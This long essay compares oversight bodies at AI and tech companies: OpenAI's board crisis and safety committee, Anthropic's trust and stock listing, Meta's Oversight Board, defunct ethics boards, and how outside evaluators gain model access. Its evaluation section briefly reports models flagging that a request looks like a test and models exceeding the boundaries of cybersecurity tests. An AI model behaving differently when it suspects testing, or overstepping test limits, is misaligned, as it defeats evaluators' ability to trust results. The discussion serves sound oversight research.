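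OpenAI had planned an October release, so somebody there had wanted to ship the model. That makes this better evidence than a promise never to release anything unsafe. OpenAI may not have given up much, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 about a month later.

The public accounts don't identify who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against the release, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, may have agreed. The board's committee may have told him that it would block the release if he went ahead. Or he may have made the decision without pressure from either, while Congress was already investigating the company. Only the committee's threat would count as stopping leadership. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a one-page record of who recommended what and when, without the technical details, which would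 reveal almost nothing useful to a rival.

### A board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's board has once used its strongest power over leadership, which is to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled the company. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. On paper, the board had complete power to do this, and no investor had a vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

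Brockman resigned the same day. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and they pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

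The directors had the right to dismiss Altman but did not control what made the company valuable. The staff could take their knowledge elsewhere, and Microsoft had the computers they needed and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chief executive would improve matters by 20 if the staff stayed but worsen them by 80 if they left. Dismissal then makes sense only if the chance of the staff leaving is below 20%. The board seems to have badly misjudged that chance, and after the staff's letter became public, refusing to bring Altman back could have left it in charge of a company with almost no staff.

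The board also lacked information it needed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. So the case against Altman depended heavily on two executives, who both signed the staff's letter. The directors explained little in public, so employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without details of the accusation against him.

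WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the next board, concluded in 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they worried about product safety. It found that they had acted within their powers but that his conduct had not required dismissal. The crisis is therefore not an example of a board failing to stop a dangerous model. The board might have kept Altman out if it had prepared an explanation, had a successor ready and had Microsoft's support.

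Still, the crisis shows why a board, like the English Parliament, needs a milder power than removing leaders. If a board orders a two-week delay, staff have much less reason to leave, and directors can later admit they were wrong.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's board has had a stronger version of this power since October 2025, when the company reorganised to make raising money easier. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26% in a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. A special class of shares gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can dismiss them at any time.

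The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to block the plan. They agreed not to in return for conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee stays within the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model meets all the company's own rules.

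The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. The committee has a real veto and rights to information. This is also an improvement on its first version in May 2024, which included Altman until he left that September.

The committee is weaker on independence than on powers. When the new structure began, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but it would mostly be dismissing members of its own board. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors can ask difficult questions, but the rest of the Foundation's board could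 easily outvote them.

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release that leadership wanted, though leadership may have avoided proposing anything the committee would refuse.

The most valuable part of the arrangement may be that OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance, and they can go to court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the state's attorney general is willing to act. No outside body protects OpenAI's own framework in this way.

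### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's founders thought this legal form was not enough because it doesn't make directors accountable to the public. In 2023 the company therefore gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

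By the time Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, that number had reached a majority. The filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Class T shares pay nothing and carry no vote on other shareholder business. The trust has five trustees, who choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, joined them.

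The trust was slow to use its power to choose directors. It chose its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024 and its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former official in the first Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

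These directors have run large organisations, but none became known for work on AI safety. The same is true of the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. The best-known AI safety researcher among the first trustees, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the American government. thezvi describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The description seems fair, though an experienced outsider may be better than a researcher at noticing when a manager is avoiding a question. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Both are busy and have no technical background in AI, so they would benefit a great deal from an internal auditor who could tell them which test results to ask for.

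Anthropic's trust can't stop a release directly. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic states in its share-sale filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can advise and replace directors, and the new directors might then delay a model or dismiss him.

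This could easily take longer than the two days between Wednesday's discovery and Friday's release in the earlier example. The trustees do have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The purpose, loops suggests, is to give them time to act through their directors.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. Before the sale, the company planned a new Class F share for an entity that its seven co-founders control. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, however many shares the public buys. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Outside investors therefore can't force Anthropic to release a model sooner or to be more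 careful.

NPR reports that the trust appoints four of the board's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects only three directors directly and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, and one of its members is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

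This condition could decide a close vote. Suppose the trust wants a seventh director who favours delaying the model's release, and the committee withholds its consent. The seat stays empty, and the trust's three directors vote for the delay while the three the founders chose vote against it. The chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, loops reports. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei could release the model even though the trust nominally chooses most of the board. He might be reluctant to, since the trust's three directors could resign in protest and explain why.

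The founders can also get rid of the trust. Anthropic's original design let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement, in case the untested institution needed correcting. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The agreement that governs the trust was still private in October 2026.

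According to NPR, dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. thezvi reads Anthropic's listing filing the same way. The employees matter because Anthropic created another class of shares for them, Class E, which carries votes on only a few special matters.

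The seven founders must be unanimous, so any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees. But the trust can restrain the founders only while they are divided or their employees support the trustees. When OpenAI's staff sided with its leadership in 2023, they and the investors had to threaten to ruin the company to defeat the board. Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trustees by voting, which might avoid a destructive crisis.

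Employees have financial reasons to support the founders. NPR estimates that the staff's shares are worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. If a long delay cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million. But many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and those who have sold some of their shares can afford to vote accordingly.

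The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its public purpose only if they own enough of it. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of more than $1 trillion, 2% would be over $20 billion, so the listing cut the minimum stake needed to sue about ten-thousandfold. Winning would still be hard, because judges accept almost any decision that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably have made. People who own no shares can't bring such a case.

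Once most of the founders have left, the special share that gives them extra votes disappears and the trust becomes the strongest force in the company. According to The Standard, the board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But thezvi expects this handover to happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If Anthropic's forecast is right, the trust may get most of its power after the most dangerous decisions have been made.

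### The two structures compared

| | OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Foundation's board chooses its own members | Trustees choose new trustees after consulting Anthropic |
| Removal | Can remove any director of the company | Can remove the directors it elects, one of them only with a committee's consent |
| Power over a release | The committee can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |
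| Information | The committee's chair attends company board meetings and sees safety information | Advance notice of certain major actions |
| Budget | The Foundation owns a large stake in the company | The trust's share pays nothing |
| Amendment | The attorneys general must hear of major changes in advance and can go to court | All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it |

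On paper, OpenAI's structure is stronger in nearly every row of the table. Its committee could stop a release the day before it was due, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade directors who owe them their seats but have no other obligation to them. Public officials also back OpenAI's arrangement. Among outsiders, only shareholders can protect Anthropic's trust from the company's founders, by refusing to vote against the trust.

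The OpenAI Foundation has more to lose financially from halting a release than Anthropic's trustees do. When OpenAI reorganised, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. The Foundation funds causes such as curing diseases, so its directors could sincerely believe that a higher share price saves lives, which might make it even harder for them to halt a profitable release. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing if the share price falls. But because their share pays nothing, they need someone else to pay for lawyers and technical advisers, and the obvious candidate is Anthropic, the company they are meant to check.

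A developer could let reviewers with no stake in the company halt a release for up to 20 working days, and let only the full board extend a halt. It could also give the reviewers a fixed annual budget that the chief executive can't cut. The chief executive would still choose what to build and could still persuade the board not to extend a halt.

These people would also need their own staff. Kolter is a professor and Narasimhan runs a drug company, so neither can read thousands of pages of test logs before a release. An internal audit unit of perhaps ten people could read them instead, with some help from outside evaluators who have access to the board. The board committees that six companies accepted in the White House Accord of September 2026 will have the same problem if they depend on management's slides. The head of the audit unit should report to the people who can halt a release, and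 only they should be able to dismiss her, a protection that Moore lacked at HBOS.

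## Can an oversight body that a company creates bind that company?

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust can appoint directors because they hold special shares. A company can also create a body that owns no shares in it and promise to follow the body's decisions, or at least consider them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has made the most elaborate promise of this kind. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta has agreed to carry out the board's rulings.

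Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018. Users were furious about the misuse of their personal data, and hate speech on the platform had contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to the board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, people inside Facebook accepted that executives shouldn't make decisions on such issues alone. The board picked its first cases in October 2020. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* describes its members as academics, media veterans and civil society figures.

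### Who pays and who appoints

Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into a trust to fund the Oversight Board's first six years, according to Lawfare, and it can't take the money back. The trust owns a small company that employs the staff and signs contracts with the members. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta selects the trustees, who formally appoint the members and share control of the budget with the board's co-chairs. The board finds its own candidates. A committee of members interviews them, and the whole board votes before any names go to the trustees. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years.

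A member can lose her seat early only for breaking the code of conduct, never because of a ruling. Some of the people Facebook consulted worried that the company would have the power to remove members (Facebook, 2019), so Facebook gave that power to the trustees. Co-chairs have less protection, because the managers of the trust's company (the trustees and the other co-chairs) can remove a co-chair from that post without finding misconduct, though she would remain an ordinary member.

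Meta can't take away the Oversight Board's powers on its own. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members to remove a power from Meta's part of the bylaws. Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) requires the approval of Facebook, most of the trustees and most of the members for any change to the charter, the board's founding document. The board's powers are therefore better protected than safety frameworks that AI developers can revise by themselves. But the board also needs Meta's consent to change how it reviews cases.

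### How a post becomes a ruling

A user whose post Meta removed, or who reported a post that Meta left up, must first appeal to Meta. If the appeal fails, the user has 15 days to ask the board for a review. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult, but the board alone decides which cases to hear. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region concerned, studies each case, and the whole board can send back the panel's draft decision. The board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing a case, or within 30 if it is urgent.

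Once the Oversight Board rules on a post, Meta has seven days to restore or remove it, unless doing so could break the law. Meta also applies the decision to identical posts in similar contexts if it decides it has the technical means. But when the board recommends changing a rule, or the software that enforces it, Meta only has to reply in public within 60 days. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, which Meta can request on general questions.

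The board depends on Meta for information. Meta may refuse a request if it thinks the board doesn't reasonably need the information, or for legal, privacy or technical reasons. In 2021 Facebook asked the board whether it had been right to suspend Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol. The board put 46 questions to the company, which declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite suspensions, and told the company to choose a proper penalty within six months. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

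Later that year, a whistleblower at Facebook leaked documents showing how far a programme called cross-check shielded famous users from the normal rules. The board had binding powers and a large staff, but it needed the leak to learn this. It complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme.

### Who counts the recommendations

Meta had given its Oversight Board more than $280 million by May 2026, and the board had issued over 200 binding rulings, according to Engadget figures repeated in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). The board says Meta has kept its promise to honour those rulings.

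The share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta has followed depends on who is counting and what they count. In its five-year report, the board says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300. In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board (2026) gives nearly the same share, 74% of 317, but includes recommendations that are still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Meta gives a higher figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, saying that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations, but it may well not implement those it is only exploring.

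The board's data team keeps its own tally, which is better than relying on Meta's. But even a recommendation that both the board and Meta count as a success can achieve little. After the Brazilian election of 2022, the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done so, and the board called this a positive step, although it had not yet seen the system in use. In October 2026 the board complained that Meta still published no figures showing whether its enforcement worked (Oversight Board, 2026). By then Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election.

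### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Users would instead add context to each other's posts through a system called Community Notes. Zuckerberg said that past moderation had led to "too much censorship", but many people saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

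Meta didn't need the board's permission for any of this, and didn't have to ask its opinion. The board at first welcomed the new approach to fact-checking. In April, however, it criticised Meta for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The board urged Meta to assess the harm the changes might do, but had no power to reverse them.

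In November 2025 Meta did ask the board for advice on taking Community Notes to other countries. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, describes the question as which factors the company should weigh in the rollout. In March 2026 the board recommended that Meta keep the programme out of repressive regimes, war zones and countries with a major election coming, or at least be very careful there. But the board did not tell Meta to halt the expansion, as Jahangir (2026) points out in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. Still, Meta consulted the board before acting abroad, which it had not done before acting in the United States.

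The episode also showed a weakness in the binding rulings. The board judges posts by Meta's own policies and values, interpreted in light of human rights law. If Meta permits an insult that it used to ban, the board has less reason to order such posts removed. Meta can therefore obey every ruling and still change the outcome of later cases by rewriting a rule.

### Does the board touch the business?

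A cynical view is that Meta gave the board power over individual posts to gain legitimacy while denying it power over the business. The small number of appeals the board can hear supports this view. In February 2024 alone, users filed more than 7 million appeals with Meta after it removed their posts under its hateful conduct rules. The board has issued about 40 rulings a year, so it would need about 175,000 years to hear them all. The board also costs Meta little. In 2024 Meta promised it at least $30 million a year, roughly what the company earned in revenue every hour and a half.

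Users can't appeal to Meta's Oversight Board about WhatsApp, private messages or items for sale on Marketplace. The board can't order Meta to change which posts its software promotes, how it sells advertising or when it launches a product.

Meta has changed its rules for users, though. On the board's advice, it now tells people which policy they supposedly broke and, where the law allows, which government asked it to remove their post. It also labels AI-generated images and videos. After the board made 32 recommendations on the cross-check programme, Meta reported that the time to resolve most cases in the programme's queue had fallen by 96%. After Meta accepted that an Iranian protest slogan could mean "down with Khamenei" as well as "death to Khamenei", the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts. All these figures come from the board or Meta, and the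 protests may have caused some of the rise. Even so, the recommendations appear to have helped far more people than the rulings did.

None of these changes threatened much of Meta's income. A case from Cambodia was more of a test. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Hun Sen talked of blocking Facebook in the country, and his government barred the board's members from entering. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts, saying that doing so would be inconsistent with its policies. That may have been the real reason, but refusing also put less of Meta's income at risk.

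The cynical view therefore holds for the company's business but not for its rules. An AI developer could copy the arrangement without giving up anything important. For example, it could create a panel that can order it to restore the accounts of wrongly banned users but can only advise on new models. The company might obey all 40 rulings the panel issues in a year and still release every model on the date the chief executive chose.

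### Four bodies with weaker protection

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council had no independent process for choosing members or settling complaints about them, so objections to a member were directed at Google.

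The independent reviewers of DeepMind Health got much further. DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, was working with British hospitals on Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients with kidney damage. In 2016 it invited a group of public figures to scrutinise this work. They were unpaid but could commission outside experts, and they published a report each year. In their second report, published in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind to explain how it would make money and how independent it was of its parent company. That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would end, saying that the panel suited a British operation and not a global one.

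DeepMind had earlier promised never to connect patients' data to Google's products. It said hospitals would still control the data after the move. Hospitals may have kept that control, but the people best placed to check had just lost their role.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the project only after nine of the 12 board members resigned, a form of pressure they could not use again. In December 2025 police in Edmonton,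 Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had the strongest formal power of the four. Its members came from both companies, and it was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for this approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then admitted using an early version and said that the board had given its approval afterwards. Microsoft could run the test without asking the board, so nobody had to abolish or overrule it.

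### What kept Meta's board going

Meta's board gets a steady supply of cases from users, which Meta doesn't control. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who say that the company's own referrals have slowed, but users can keep appealing. The Deployment Safety Board also had a defined job, but it relied on the companies to bring it their plans. Users notice when their posts disappear, but hardly anyone in India could have known that some search results came from an unreleased model. An AI developer that creates a similar body should therefore let safety staff and outside evaluators start a review.

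A right to publish didn't prevent the end of DeepMind's review panel or the breakup of Axon's board. The right works better if the company also has to reply. Meta refused to suspend Hun Sen, but it had to say so publicly and give a reason that others could criticize. At Axon, Smith announced his drones without first having to explain publicly why he was ignoring an 8–4 vote. An AI developer would need to reply before releasing the model, and 60 days is far too long a deadline when the release is days away.

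Protecting members from dismissal is of little use if the company can abolish the whole body. Google abolished its oversight body openly, and DeepMind ended its own by moving the work it oversaw to another part of the group. A founding agreement could keep oversight in place after such a move by naming the activity to be watched, such as handling patient records, and binding whichever part of the company takes it over.

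The board's funding probably mattered most. When the board rebuked Meta in April 2025, the trust already held enough money to run the board into 2027, and Meta couldn't take any of it back. But this protection weakens as the money runs out. In April 2026 Platformer reported that Meta had cut the board's funding and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and that it might stop paying after that. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) notes that Meta had spent the previous year dismantling much of its moderation system.

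Eight weeks later, Meta added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028. If that has to cover all of 2028, it is less than half the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024. Tolomia reports that only half of the 2028 money had reached the board by late May. When the bylaws were new, Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* described the company's power over the budget as a threat to the board's independence, but predicted that fear of a backlash would restrain the company. The bad publicity in April may have helped produce the $13 million, although the two sides were already negotiating.

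The uncertainty doesn't seem to have silenced the board. In Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, one of the board's co-chairs warmly thanked Meta's leadership, but the harsh statement about elections came less than five months later. A company that wanted to remove the temptation to be polite could pay each January for the year that begins five years later. If it stopped paying out of anger, the board would still have five years of money while it looked for another funder.

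Meta's Oversight Board is already looking to work with other companies. In July 2026 it published tests of how ten AI models might restrict their users' free expression, but no other company has publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The board would have to change its governing documents to work for AI companies, and Meta has not moved that change forward. So although Meta can't punish the board for a ruling, it can make it hard for the board to stop depending on Meta.

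### How much five cases can show

Locked-in funding, a defined set of cases, a right to publish, a company's duty to reply and protection from dismissal can occur in 32 combinations, but this comparison covers only five bodies. The one with all five features is also the richest and most famous, so we can't tell which feature helped it survive. As with dictators' parliaments, the features may also result from the founder's commitment rather than create it. Bodies that collapse in public also get more attention than those that quietly do their job or do nothing.

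Comparing one body with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Axon's board had much the same role in 2019, when the company took its advice on face recognition, as in 2022, when Smith ignored its advice on drones. The main difference was how badly he wanted the product. Meta likewise took plenty of advice about notices and labels, then changed its main policies without asking for any. This suggests that money and protection can keep a body operating and giving advice, but don't make leaders follow advice they strongly dislike. That would require the body's decision on the product itself to be binding and the company to be unable to go ahead without it. Of the five, only Axon's board is publicly known to have stopped something its chief executive badly wanted, and most of its members had to resign to do it.

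## How can outsiders see enough without taking secrets or decisions away?

Meta's Oversight Board could give binding orders, but it didn't learn how the company shielded famous users until after a leak. Third-party evaluators of AI models usually can't give orders, so their influence depends even more on what the company lets them see.

### What each kind of access can test

An evaluator with the same access as a customer types questions into the finished model and reads the answers. If she gets working attack code, she has proved that the safeguards can fail, but getting none proves much less. If one harmful request in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, an evaluator who tries 1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while a million such requests from the public would produce about 100 failures. The company risks little by allowing this kind of test, though a rival could train an imitation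 on enough of the answers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors miss too much if they can only question a model and read its answers. It says they should also be able to examine and alter the model's internals, and read documents about how the company built and tested it.

A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may lack the knowledge, or may have it and decline. An evaluator can tell which if she can also test a version without filters or safety training. The difference matters because users may later find a way around the safeguards. It also helps her to see the model's reasoning traces, or chains of thought. If a trace mentions that a request looks like a test, the refusal that follows is weak evidence of how the model will respond to real users.

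This access carries more risk. Rivals can train their own models on the traces, and a version without safeguards is dangerous in itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some tests of this kind lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its answers. With the weights, an evaluator can train the model a little further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or look for internal patterns that accompany false answers. With the training data, she can check whether the model scored well on a test because it had already seen the questions. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the data may contain personal details and clues to the company's methods. The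 company can often avoid handing over the weights by running the extra training itself, on the evaluator's instructions, and letting her test the resulting model. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) discusses giving outside researchers the minimum access their work needs.

An evaluator needs documents, interviews with staff and records of decisions to find out whether the chief executive read a model's test results before approving its release, because questioning the model won't show this. These sources can reveal business plans, unreleased designs and the names of employees who complained. But they needn't expose the model itself, so a company that refuses to share the model's weights could still let an evaluator read its safety committee's minutes.

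### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, while a company audit checks whether the company does what it claims. Suppose a developer announces that it releases no model until it has passed a cybersecurity test. An evaluator could run the test herself. An auditor would ask whether staff tested the same version they released and who saw the result, which could reveal that the developer ignores its own rules. Even if the developer follows them, an evaluation could show that the rules miss the danger.

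Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told Fortune that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside testing. He co-founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to change this. His *The Launch of AVERI* defines auditing broadly, to include both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards.

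AVERI has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time, much as outside testers already do. At the highest, they would check continuously, using methods that hold up against deliberate deception. According to the security blog RockCyber, AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible. If so, no outsider can currently rule out that a determined company is hiding something, even after a clean audit.

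The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for evaluators called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, says that under AEF-1 it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. It discloses who paid, which versions of the model it could use and for how long, and whether the access was too limited. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't have a result removed just for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. The developer can therefore protect its secrets and decide when to release the model, but it doesn't control what SecureBio concludes.

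Evaluators also keep some information secret. SecureBio withholds some test questions from everyone outside the organisation, and it gives developers only overall scores on its private tests. If a developer knew which questions its model had failed, it could train the model on those and raise the score without making the model any safer. If a model scored markedly differently on the secret questions than on the others, that would suggest something like this had happened.

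OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test models that use tools and work through long tasks. Suppose a model fails to break into a practice server when it has ten minutes and no tools, but succeeds with a day and the right software. A report that the model "failed a hacking test" would be true but misleading. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI summarises what evaluators should disclose: the system they tested, its tools and supporting software, how they got the best performance out of it, the resources they used and how they checked the results. This is sound advice for testing models, but a company could follow all of it without letting anyone see how it makes decisions.

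### The developer's reasons for limits

Developers gain from outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says it protects against blind spots, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says it adds expertise and independent methods. But each person who gets access is another person an attacker could steal it from. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Attackers could get in just as easily through a small evaluation nonprofit with a few dozen laptops.

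Trade secrets are harder to protect than files because people remember them. An evaluator who learns that a training method failed can't forget it when she later joins a rival, and she may save the rival a year of work without copying a document. Companies also hold their customers' conversations, which can include medical questions and details of unreleased products, and the customers never agreed to let an outside researcher read them. For many purposes, the company could remove names from the conversations, or run the researcher's search itself and give her only the counts.

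Some findings would be dangerous to publish. A report that explains exactly how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else make one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure". Evaluators would be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, so the public could learn that safeguards failed without learning how to defeat them.

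Developers can also reasonably want clear responsibility for decisions. Suppose an evaluator has to approve a release and does, and the model then helps someone shut down a hospital. The company could blame the evaluator, and she could point to files she never received. Responsibility is clearer if the evaluator reports what she found and how confident she is, and a named executive signs the decision to release. This is a reason to leave the decision with the company, but not to show the evaluator less.

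### Letting someone look without letting her copy

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on how to give outsiders access safely. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), relates types of access to the threats they create. These include theft, tampering and exploitation by hostile states, according to ThreatCluster. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the taskforce found that access varies enormously between companies and countries, with no agreed vocabulary or common framework. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate from scratch with a company that knows far more about what there is to see.

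Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Developers then need a practical way to let evaluators study sensitive material without letting them take it away.

An outside reviewer can work in a room on the company's premises, using a supervised machine that has no internet connection and records which files she opens. The company can vet a few named people instead of a whole organisation. Before she leaves, someone can check her notes for secrets. These measures protect files well but do little about what she remembers, so the company might also ask her not to work for a rival for a year.

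Supervision also has a drawback for the evaluator. If the company can see that she searched for one manager's name 40 times, it knows whom she suspects and perhaps which employee talked to her. An outside law firm could hold the activity records instead, as with employees' messages to evaluators.

Redactions can have a time limit. The exact wording that defeats a safeguard could stay secret until the company has fixed the flaw, or for 90 days, whichever comes first. The deadline prevents the company from hiding an embarrassment indefinitely in the name of security. A design that would still help rivals a year later needs longer protection. In that case, the evaluator can say what kind of information is missing and whether it matters to her conclusions.

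### Six days at OpenAI

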